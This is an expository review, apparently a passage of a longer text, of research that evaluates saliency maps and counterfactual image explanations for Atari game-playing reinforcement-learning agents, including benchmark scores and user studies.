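LIME did badly on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares the edges in two maps. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME uses the same patches before and after scrambling, so the patches' borders stay in place even when their brightness changes. A map can therefore do badly on this check because of how it is drawn.

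### The situation and the action

For the insertion check, Huber and colleagues had to decide which output to measure. A Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is, so they measured the Q-value and, separately, the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

This is how much the action's Q-value exceeds the average for all $n$ actions. In the earlier example, masking the ball lowered the Q-value for left from 10 to 4, but its advantage stayed at about 0.17.

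The table shows Huber and colleagues' insertion scores when they used black to cover the hidden parts of the screen. They tried three ways of dividing the screen for LIME, and the table includes only one. Scores can be compared only within a row, and the last column gives the score for a random map.

| Game and output | Occlusion | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
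| *Ms. Pac-Man*, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| *Frostbite*, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| *Space Invaders*, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
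| *Frostbite*, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| *Space Invaders*, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Occlusion and LIME did best on the Q-value, and SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout. The same method could do well on one output and badly on the other. In Breakout, for example, SARFA scored well above the random map on the advantage and slightly below it on the Q-value.

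The displayed score in *Ms. Pac-Man* shows how this could affect a viewer. The other methods often highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. A viewer might conclude from a SARFA map that the agent ignores the score, or from an occlusion map that the agent relies on it. Both conclusions could be partly right if the agent uses the score to predict its reward but not to choose its moves. Huber and colleagues point out that a player doesn't need the score to choose well, but this agent might use it anyway, since the *Amidar* agent played worse when its displayed score was false.

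### Black squares and grey squares

The material used to cover pixels mattered even more. Huber and colleagues repeated the insertion check with random noise over the hidden pixels, and made occlusion maps with grey squares instead of black ones. These are the Q-value scores for the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent.

| Map | Check with black | Check with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
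| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each occlusion map did very well on one check and worse than a random map on the other, although the agent, states and formula were the same. Black is close to the background colour in most of these games, so a black square removes whatever it covers, while a grey square adds something new to the screen. SARFA with blurring also did better on the noise check and worse on the black one, even though blurring was meant to avoid this dependence on colour.

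Huber and colleagues conclude that no method identifies the most relevant part of the screen in general. Each one measures something narrower, such as which objects' presence affects the choice of action. They advise researchers to decide what they want to know first, then search systematically for suitable settings instead of adjusting a map until it looks reasonable.

Their ranking of the methods is less certain than this general conclusion. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept, for each method, the best one that could draw a map within three seconds. This limit lowered some methods' tuning scores much more than others'. Greydanus and colleagues' method fell from 3.08 to 0.94, while RISE fell only from 3.21 to 2.66. They also tested only one agent per game, so the ranking might differ for another agent.

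### Four methods over the course of training

Saliency methods that disagree about a single map may still agree about broader patterns. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* added up the saliency on each object over the same 50 inputs throughout training. Because the inputs stayed the same, any change in the totals had to come from the network. A method that only traced edges in the inputs would have produced the same totals each time.

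In Breakout, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle under all four training algorithms, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Under DQN and a closely related algorithm, it later shifted back to the bricks. The researchers attributed part of this return to the store of past experience that these two algorithms reuse in training. With a larger store, the bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25 to about 60 per cent.

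The researchers drew most of their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and repeated the main analyses with plain gradients, smoothed gradients, and blurring. All four methods showed the same reliance on bricks in the DQN-type agents, but they differed in how much saliency they gave each object. For the actor-critic agents, for example, smoothed gradients gave the bricks more saliency than the other methods did.

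The researchers also built two variants of Pong with two balls. In the first, only the first ball affected the reward, and in the second, the agent also earned a point for hitting the second ball. All four methods found more saliency on the first ball in the first variant and on the second ball in the second variant. When agents could reach only one ball, they usually went for the more salient one. This agreement between the methods and the agents' behaviour is much better evidence than any single map.

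Three of the methods placed over 60 per cent of the saliency on the background, while relevance propagation placed much less there. The researchers saw this as a reason to prefer relevance propagation. Its maps are easier to read, but focusing on objects doesn't make them more accurate, since a program that only traced edges would also focus on objects. An object's size also affected its total saliency. Doubling the size of the ball substantially increased its saliency before the agent had learned anything.

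These totals describe the network's last hidden layer, not its output. In the actor-critic agents, the policy and the value estimate share this layer, so the totals don't distinguish what affects one from what affects the other.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared agents' saliency maps with where people look. They used eye-tracking recordings of people playing six Atari games slowly enough to consider each move. Agents reach different situations from people, so the researchers trained a network to predict where a person would look on any screen. Its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.56 on new recordings.

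They measured similarity in two ways. The first was the correlation between the agent's map and the predicted gaze. The second was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which mainly penalizes a map for missing places where people look:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i h_i \ln\frac{h_i}{m_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the share of human gaze at location $i$ and $m_i$ is the share of saliency there. Suppose people look at the ball 80 per cent of the time and the paddle 20 per cent. A map with 40 per cent of its saliency on the ball, 10 on the paddle and 50 on the score has a divergence of 0.69. A map with 10 per cent on the ball and 90 on the paddle has a divergence of 1.36, which is worse because so little of the saliency is on the ball.

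The average correlation with human gaze was 0.17 for untrained agents and 0.32 for trained ones. Similarity and game score rose together during training, with an average correlation of about 0.8 on both measures. This doesn't show that focusing on the right things improved the agents' play, because anything that increases steadily during training would also correlate with the score. But the pattern also held across agents trained with other algorithms, where those with more human-like maps tended to score higher (r = 0.63 on average over five games).

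None of this shows that the maps are faithful. The gaze predictor's own output would do best on this test, and it was made without any access to the agent. A faithful map should differ from human gaze whenever the agent relies on something that people don't look at. When Guo and colleagues changed the discount factor so that Breakout agents valued distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, the agents' maps centred on the number of lives left, which players rarely look at. Those maps may accurately reflect agents with different priorities.

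Gaze is also an incomplete record of what people use, since they can remember an object or see it in their peripheral vision. More human-like maps did not always accompany good decisions, either. In *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Seaquest*, the agents' maps were more human-like just before they lost a life than at other times. Guo and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agents attended to the danger but chose bad actions.

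That interpretation requires the maps to be faithful, but Guo and colleagues used Greydanus and colleagues' formula, and in the later benchmark its maps depended little on the output layer. They report an average correlation of 0.92 between the maps of agents trained from different random starting points. This shows that the method is consistent, but not that it is faithful, because an edge tracer that ignored the agent would also produce consistent maps. Guo and colleagues accept that saliency maps are exploratory, and suggest using differences from human gaze to find cases worth testing.

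### Predicting actions from masked frames

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, made maps for both people and agents from recorded play alone. One network learns to hide as much of the screen as possible, while another predicts the player's next action from what remains. During training, features from an unrelated frame fill the hidden areas, so the first network has to leave visible the parts needed for the prediction.

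On six Atari games, human actions could be predicted from less of the screen than the agents' actions could, although the size of the difference varied widely between games. The maps for people also matched recent human gaze better, with an average score of 3.26 compared with 2.49 for the agents' maps (p = 0.0003). A random map would score 1. The researchers randomly split frames between training and testing, so many test frames probably had near-identical neighbours in the training set, and the prediction accuracies may be too high.

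This method finds information sufficient to predict an action, which may not be the information the agent used. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated, so a predictor could keep the ball and hide the paddle even if the agent was following the paddle. A perturbation map at least measures the agent's own network.

Neither Krauss and Yairi nor *Attention Trajectories* recruited anyone to read maps. Krauss and Yairi took their human data from existing recordings of four players per game. A network predicted actions from the masked frames, so their results are not evidence that a person could do the same.

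### When a map doesn't help people

If participants do no better with a saliency map than without one, there are at least three possible reasons. The method may have produced a map that is inaccurate or that shows something other than what the participants' task required. The display may have been hard to read. Or people may be unable to get what they need from any map of the parts of the input an agent is sensitive to, however accurate and clear it is.

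All three could explain the 2021 *Ms. Pac-Man* study, in which maps added almost nothing to well-chosen clips. Its maps were not sensitive enough to the last layers of the network, and participants had to follow moving green highlights during play. In the 2018 experiment, Iyer and colleagues asked which way Pac-Man would go, but their maps showed effects on a Q-value, which may reflect the situation more than the choice of direction. A map of the advantage would have suited the task better. Neither result is strong evidence against saliency maps in general.

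A study could separate these explanations by showing participants the same agent in the same scenes with different saliency maps. It could use one display to compare a method that does well on the relevant checks with one that does badly, and also show the better method's maps in a simpler display. If only the more accurate maps helped, the method probably caused the earlier failures. If the simpler display helped, the cause would be the presentation. If nothing helped, the case against the idea itself would be much stronger, though researchers could still try other methods.

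The chess experiment came closest to this design. It tested three methods on the same kind of puzzle, and the reported results differed greatly between them. The reporting is too unclear to establish the size of the differences, but they suggest that the choice of method can determine whether a user study finds a benefit, no effect or harm.

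## Do other explanations help people more than saliency maps?

To test whether another kind of explanation helps people more than saliency maps, researchers need to give comparable groups the same task with the same agents, showing one group saliency maps and the other the alternative. Anderson and colleagues did this with reward bars in an experiment published in 2019. Many later experiments had no saliency group and compared a new explanation with no explanation, or with another version of the same idea.

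### Showing what would have to change

A counterfactual image is a game frame with a small change that would make the agent act differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from *Space Invaders*, in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens. The agent moves left and shoots in the original frame, but it would move right in the altered frame, where one alien is missing.

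A saliency map of the original frame might highlight the same alien, but it would not show how the alien influences the agent's choice of action or what the agent would do otherwise. *GANterfactual-RL* gives the example of a Pac-Man agent that doesn't take the shortest path to a power pill. The agent may be avoiding a nearby ghost, or it may not have recognized the path. If the agent takes the path once the ghost is gone, the first explanation is more likely. A saliency map that highlighted the ghost would show only that the ghost affected the agent's output.

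### How the altered frame is made

Olson and colleagues start with a trained agent, whose network converts each frame into 256 internal numbers and then into a probability for each action. They add further networks to draw the pictures. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and a generator rebuilds the frame from these and the agent's action probabilities. They also train another network to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, and train the encoder to make this as hard as possible. The 16 numbers therefore mainly describe the parts of the scene that don't affect the action, and the generator has to infer the rest from the probabilities.

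Suppose the agent gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.1. If the researchers raise the probability of "right", the generator draws a frame that fits the new probabilities. Setting it straight to 1 could produce an unrealistic picture, because the agent seldom outputs such a value. They therefore look for the smallest change to the agent's internal numbers that makes the new action the most probable:

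$$\min_{z^*} \lVert z^* - z \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a \pi(z^*,a) = a'$$

Here $z$ is a compressed version of the internal numbers for the original frame, $z^*$ is the altered version, $\pi(z^*,a)$ is the resulting probability of action $a$, and $a'$ is the new action. The generator then draws the frame from the original 16 numbers and the new probabilities.

This condition applies to the internal numbers, not the picture, so the method doesn't guarantee that the agent would take the new action if given the finished picture as input.

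### Finding the agent that can't see its ship

Olson and colleagues first asked 30 people to rate how real images looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97 and counterfactual images 4.00. They reported that the difference was not significant (p = 0.458), but a gap of almost a full point gives little reason to think the two looked equally real.

In the main experiment, 60 people who were not experts in machine learning compared two *Space Invaders* agents with similar scores. One agent could not see its own ship because the researchers had masked it in the input. Participants watched a video of each agent, then said which one was faulty and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

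Participants then studied ten explanations for each agent, each consisting of the original frame, an altered frame and a picture highlighting the differences. They ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own answers, and answered the two original questions again.

Half of the participants saw the generated images. The other half saw real frames in which the agent had taken a different action. The researchers chose each of these by searching 25 million frames for the one whose internal representation was closest to that of the original frame. Neither group saw saliency maps.

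| Correct answers, out of 30 people | Generated images | Closest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent, after the videos | 17 | 19 |
| Faulty agent, after the explanations | 27 | 14 |
| Specific fault, after the videos | 0 | 0 |
| Specific fault, after the explanations | 18 | 5 |

The generated images clearly worked better than the real frames. A difference as large as 27 to 14 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. (The paper's text also reports that the real frames significantly helped people identify the faulty agent, but its table shows that fewer people did so afterwards.)

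Saliency maps might have worked just as well on this task. In the images for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, so participants only had to notice which of four objects stayed the same. A perturbation map would have offered a similar clue. Blurring something an agent can't see doesn't change its output, so the ship would have been dark on every map.

The highlights also looked much like a saliency map, and Olson and colleagues modelled them on Greydanus and colleagues' display. They marked the pixels that differed between the two frames, rather than the agent's sensitivity to each pixel. When participants rated which part of each generated explanation they had used, "mostly highlights" was the most common answer, at 34 per cent. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a kind of heat map.

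Olson and colleagues also used a stronger setting for the faulty agent than for the other one, so that its images would change visibly. Very strong settings distort the picture, so some participants may have picked the faulty agent because its images looked odder, though this would not have told them that the agent couldn't see the ship.

### A simpler way to make the images

*GANterfactual-RL* treats the problem as translation between groups of pictures, much as an image program might turn a horse into a zebra. The researchers sorted game frames by the action the agent chose in each, then trained a generator $G$ to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. The result had to look like a real frame and had to look, to a second network, like a frame from the new group. The generator also had to be able to reverse the change:

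$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1$$

Here $s$ is the original frame, $a$ is the agent's action and $a'$ is the new action. This penalty rises if, for example, a pellet is lost when a "left" frame is turned into a "right" frame and back. The generator therefore learns to make only the necessary changes.

The second network only approximates the agent, so the researchers fed the finished pictures to the agent itself and counted how often it took the intended action.

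| Agent | *GANterfactual-RL* | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, ordinary score | 59% | 28% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% |
| *Space Invaders*, normal | 70% | 18% |
| *Space Invaders*, can't see its ship | 53% | 17% |

Even with the newer method, about half of the *Pac-Man* images were wrong about what the agent would do. The older method was wrong more than 80 per cent of the time on the *Space Invaders* agents from Olson and colleagues' experiment, in which 27 of 30 people had found the faulty agent. An explanation can evidently help people with a task even if its claim about the agent is usually false.

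The check may have been too harsh because the researchers gave the agents four copies of the same picture. These agents normally receive four successive frames, from which they can detect movement, and they might respond differently to a moving alien.

### Telling three Pac-Man agents apart

*GANterfactual-RL* then tested both kinds of image on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw five important moments from each of the three Pac-Man agents, with the agent's action written above each picture. Two groups could also move a slider to turn each picture gradually into a counterfactual image. The third group saw only the original pictures, and again no group saw saliency maps.

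Participants had to pick out the object that mattered most to each agent's strategy, such as power pills. They scored an average of 0.80 out of 3 without counterfactual images, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' images, and 1.65 with the new ones. They did significantly better with the new images than without counterfactual images (p = 0.001). The improvement over Olson and colleagues' images was less certain (p = 0.038, one-sided test), although the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

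Excluding some participants may have exaggerated these differences. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and removed those who never looked at a counterfactual image, wrote nonsense or finished much too quickly. This left 30 people in the group without counterfactuals, 28 with the older images and 23 with the new ones. Only people who had counterfactual images could be removed for not looking at them, so the exclusions probably removed more careless people from those groups. If all the excluded people had scored zero, the averages would have been 0.80, 1.10 and 1.27. The group with the new images would still have scored higher than the group without counterfactuals, but only slightly higher than the group with the older images.

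Understanding the agents' strategies better did not help people choose between them. Neither kind of image made a significant difference when participants picked the agent that would score more points or survive longer. The researchers suggest that people also need to know the game well enough to judge which strategy suits which purpose. For example, an aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

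After the first task, people were also less satisfied when they had seen the older counterfactual images (an average of 3.20 out of 5) than when they had seen no counterfactuals (3.77, p = 0.004). The researchers report only that the new images did not raise satisfaction, but the p-value of 0.996 on their one-sided test suggests that the new images lowered it. Some participants complained about visual flaws.

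### Unrealistic images and mixed causes

A generated frame may show something that could never happen in the game. One of Olson and colleagues' images for the submarine game *Seaquest* contained two player submarines, although no training frame had two. The generator also sometimes left out small objects, such as shots. A viewer could easily mistake such an omission for the reason the agent changed its action.

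Even a realistic picture can contain several changes at once. If a ghost disappears, a pellet appears and Pac-Man moves slightly, the viewer can't tell which change made the agent turn right. Atrey and colleagues had warned about the same problem with "fat-hand" changes to a game, which alter several things together. Olson and colleagues' real frames were an extreme case. They showed actions the agent had actually taken, but sometimes many aliens had appeared or vanished, or a new game had begun. These frames confused participants, who said they couldn't see how the picture related to the agent's decision.

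The usual measures of how much an image changes don't measure how easy the change is to interpret. For the Pac-Man agent rewarded for surviving, the newer method altered 55 per cent of the colour values in a typical frame, but by an average of only about 0.5 per cent of the full range. Most of these changes would be invisible, while removing one small pellet would barely affect either percentage.

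As with saliency maps, researchers could check the suggested cause by changing only that one thing, such as the ghost, in the game itself.

### Scores from different experiments

*GANterfactual-RL* compares its result with those of two other studies. It reports that people achieved 37 per cent of the maximum score with saliency maps, 60 per cent with reward bars and 50 per cent with its own new counterfactual images, although its average of 1.65 out of 3 is 55 per cent. These figures can't be used to rank the three kinds of explanation because the tasks and scoring rules were different.

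In the reward-bar study, participants chose among three answers, so guessing would score 33 per cent. In the counterfactual study, they could pick one or two objects from six, which allows 21 answers. Only two of these earned the point, the right object alone and the right object with Pac-Man, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. In the saliency study, participants could choose up to three objects and lost points for wrong ones.

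Comparing each explanation with its own control group would be better, but still not enough, because the control groups saw different material. The saliency study's control group watched video clips, while the counterfactual study's saw only still pictures, which left more for an explanation to add. It would be just as misleading to compare the 90 per cent who found the faulty *Space Invaders* agent with the 58 per cent who chose the better *Breakout* agent using Greydanus and colleagues' maps, because the first group knew that one agent had a fault and had a list of four possible causes.

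### Guessing an agent's goal

In 2025, Towers and colleagues directly compared saliency maps with three other types of explanation. They trained four *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose which of the four goals that agent had.

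Each of the 100 participants used all four kinds of explanation, in random order. They answered four questions with each, which gave 400 answers per explanation. The saliency maps came from SARFA, the method from the chess experiment. The alternatives were a video of the agent's past play from a similar situation, text and a chart showing its expected rewards over the next 40 steps, and a sentence stating its next action.

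| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar play | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

(The confidence columns combine "confident" and "very confident" answers.)

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, and with 400 answers the result for saliency maps is well within the range expected from guessing. Yet people were confident in nearly half of their answers. With the forecast of rewards, people did better than chance overall, mainly because of the agent whose goal was to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, and people identified its goal 50.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. Only the video helped people identify every goal, with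 accuracy between 40.5 and 69.3 per cent.

For all four goals, the most common answer among people with saliency maps was wrong. Towers and colleagues infer that people and neural networks disagree about which features matter to a goal. They may be right, but random guessing would also produce this result about a third of the time. The clearest error was about the agent that tried to lose a life. In 37 of 100 answers, people identified it as the one that ate dots.

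People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They rated their understanding of the next-action sentence at 3.50 out of 5, almost as high as the video at 3.56, although they were right far more often with the video. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating, 3.01, even though they did better with it than with the saliency maps, which they rated 3.23.

This is good evidence that the video was more useful than a SARFA map for identifying these goals. The comparison used the same people, agents and game screens, so it avoids the problems of comparing separate studies. But the task favoured the video, because a goal becomes visible over many moves and the video let people watch the agent pursue it. A saliency map for one move may contain too little information to identify the goal, even if the map is perfectly accurate. For example, an agent that eats dots and an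 agent that tries to survive may both respond strongly to a nearby ghost.

Testing saliency maps drawn over the same videos would show whether the maps add anything to watching the agent play. Huber and colleagues did something close to this in 2021 and found that maps added almost nothing to well-chosen clips. The newer experiment also did not include counterfactual images, so it can't show how saliency maps compare with them.

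*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested six kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and feature importance, on 286 people, and emphasizes the benefits of counterfactuals. Feature importance measures how much each input matters, as a saliency map does, but it need not be a heat map, so the result may not apply to coloured game screens.

### Other recent experiments

Several other studies test possible alternatives to saliency maps but don't compare them with saliency maps. *ACTER* (2024) explained crashes in a driving task by showing how different earlier actions could have prevented them. People rated these explanations as significantly more useful than explanations that didn't suggest what to do differently, but they identified the correct action about as often as the other group (42.59 per cent of the time, compared with 42.22 per cent). *RACCER* (2023) compared its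 counterfactuals with those of *GANterfactual-RL*, in groups of 58 and 63 people. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compared explanations with no explanation among 70 people who tried to find the causes of an agent's failures.

Two experiments from 2026 also do not settle whether other explanations help people more than saliency maps. In *CausalXRL* (2026), experts predicted an agent's plan in a strategy game, such as which units it would build to counter an enemy. One group had cause-and-effect diagrams. The control group could look back at earlier states of the game, which gave it information the other group lacked, as in the 2018 *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment.

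Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) gave people explanations while they played alongside an agent. Of 38 participants, 14 received text explanations, 10 received audio and 14 received none. The explanations did not significantly improve performance, but the researchers had planned a sample that could detect only large effects, so a modest benefit remains possible.
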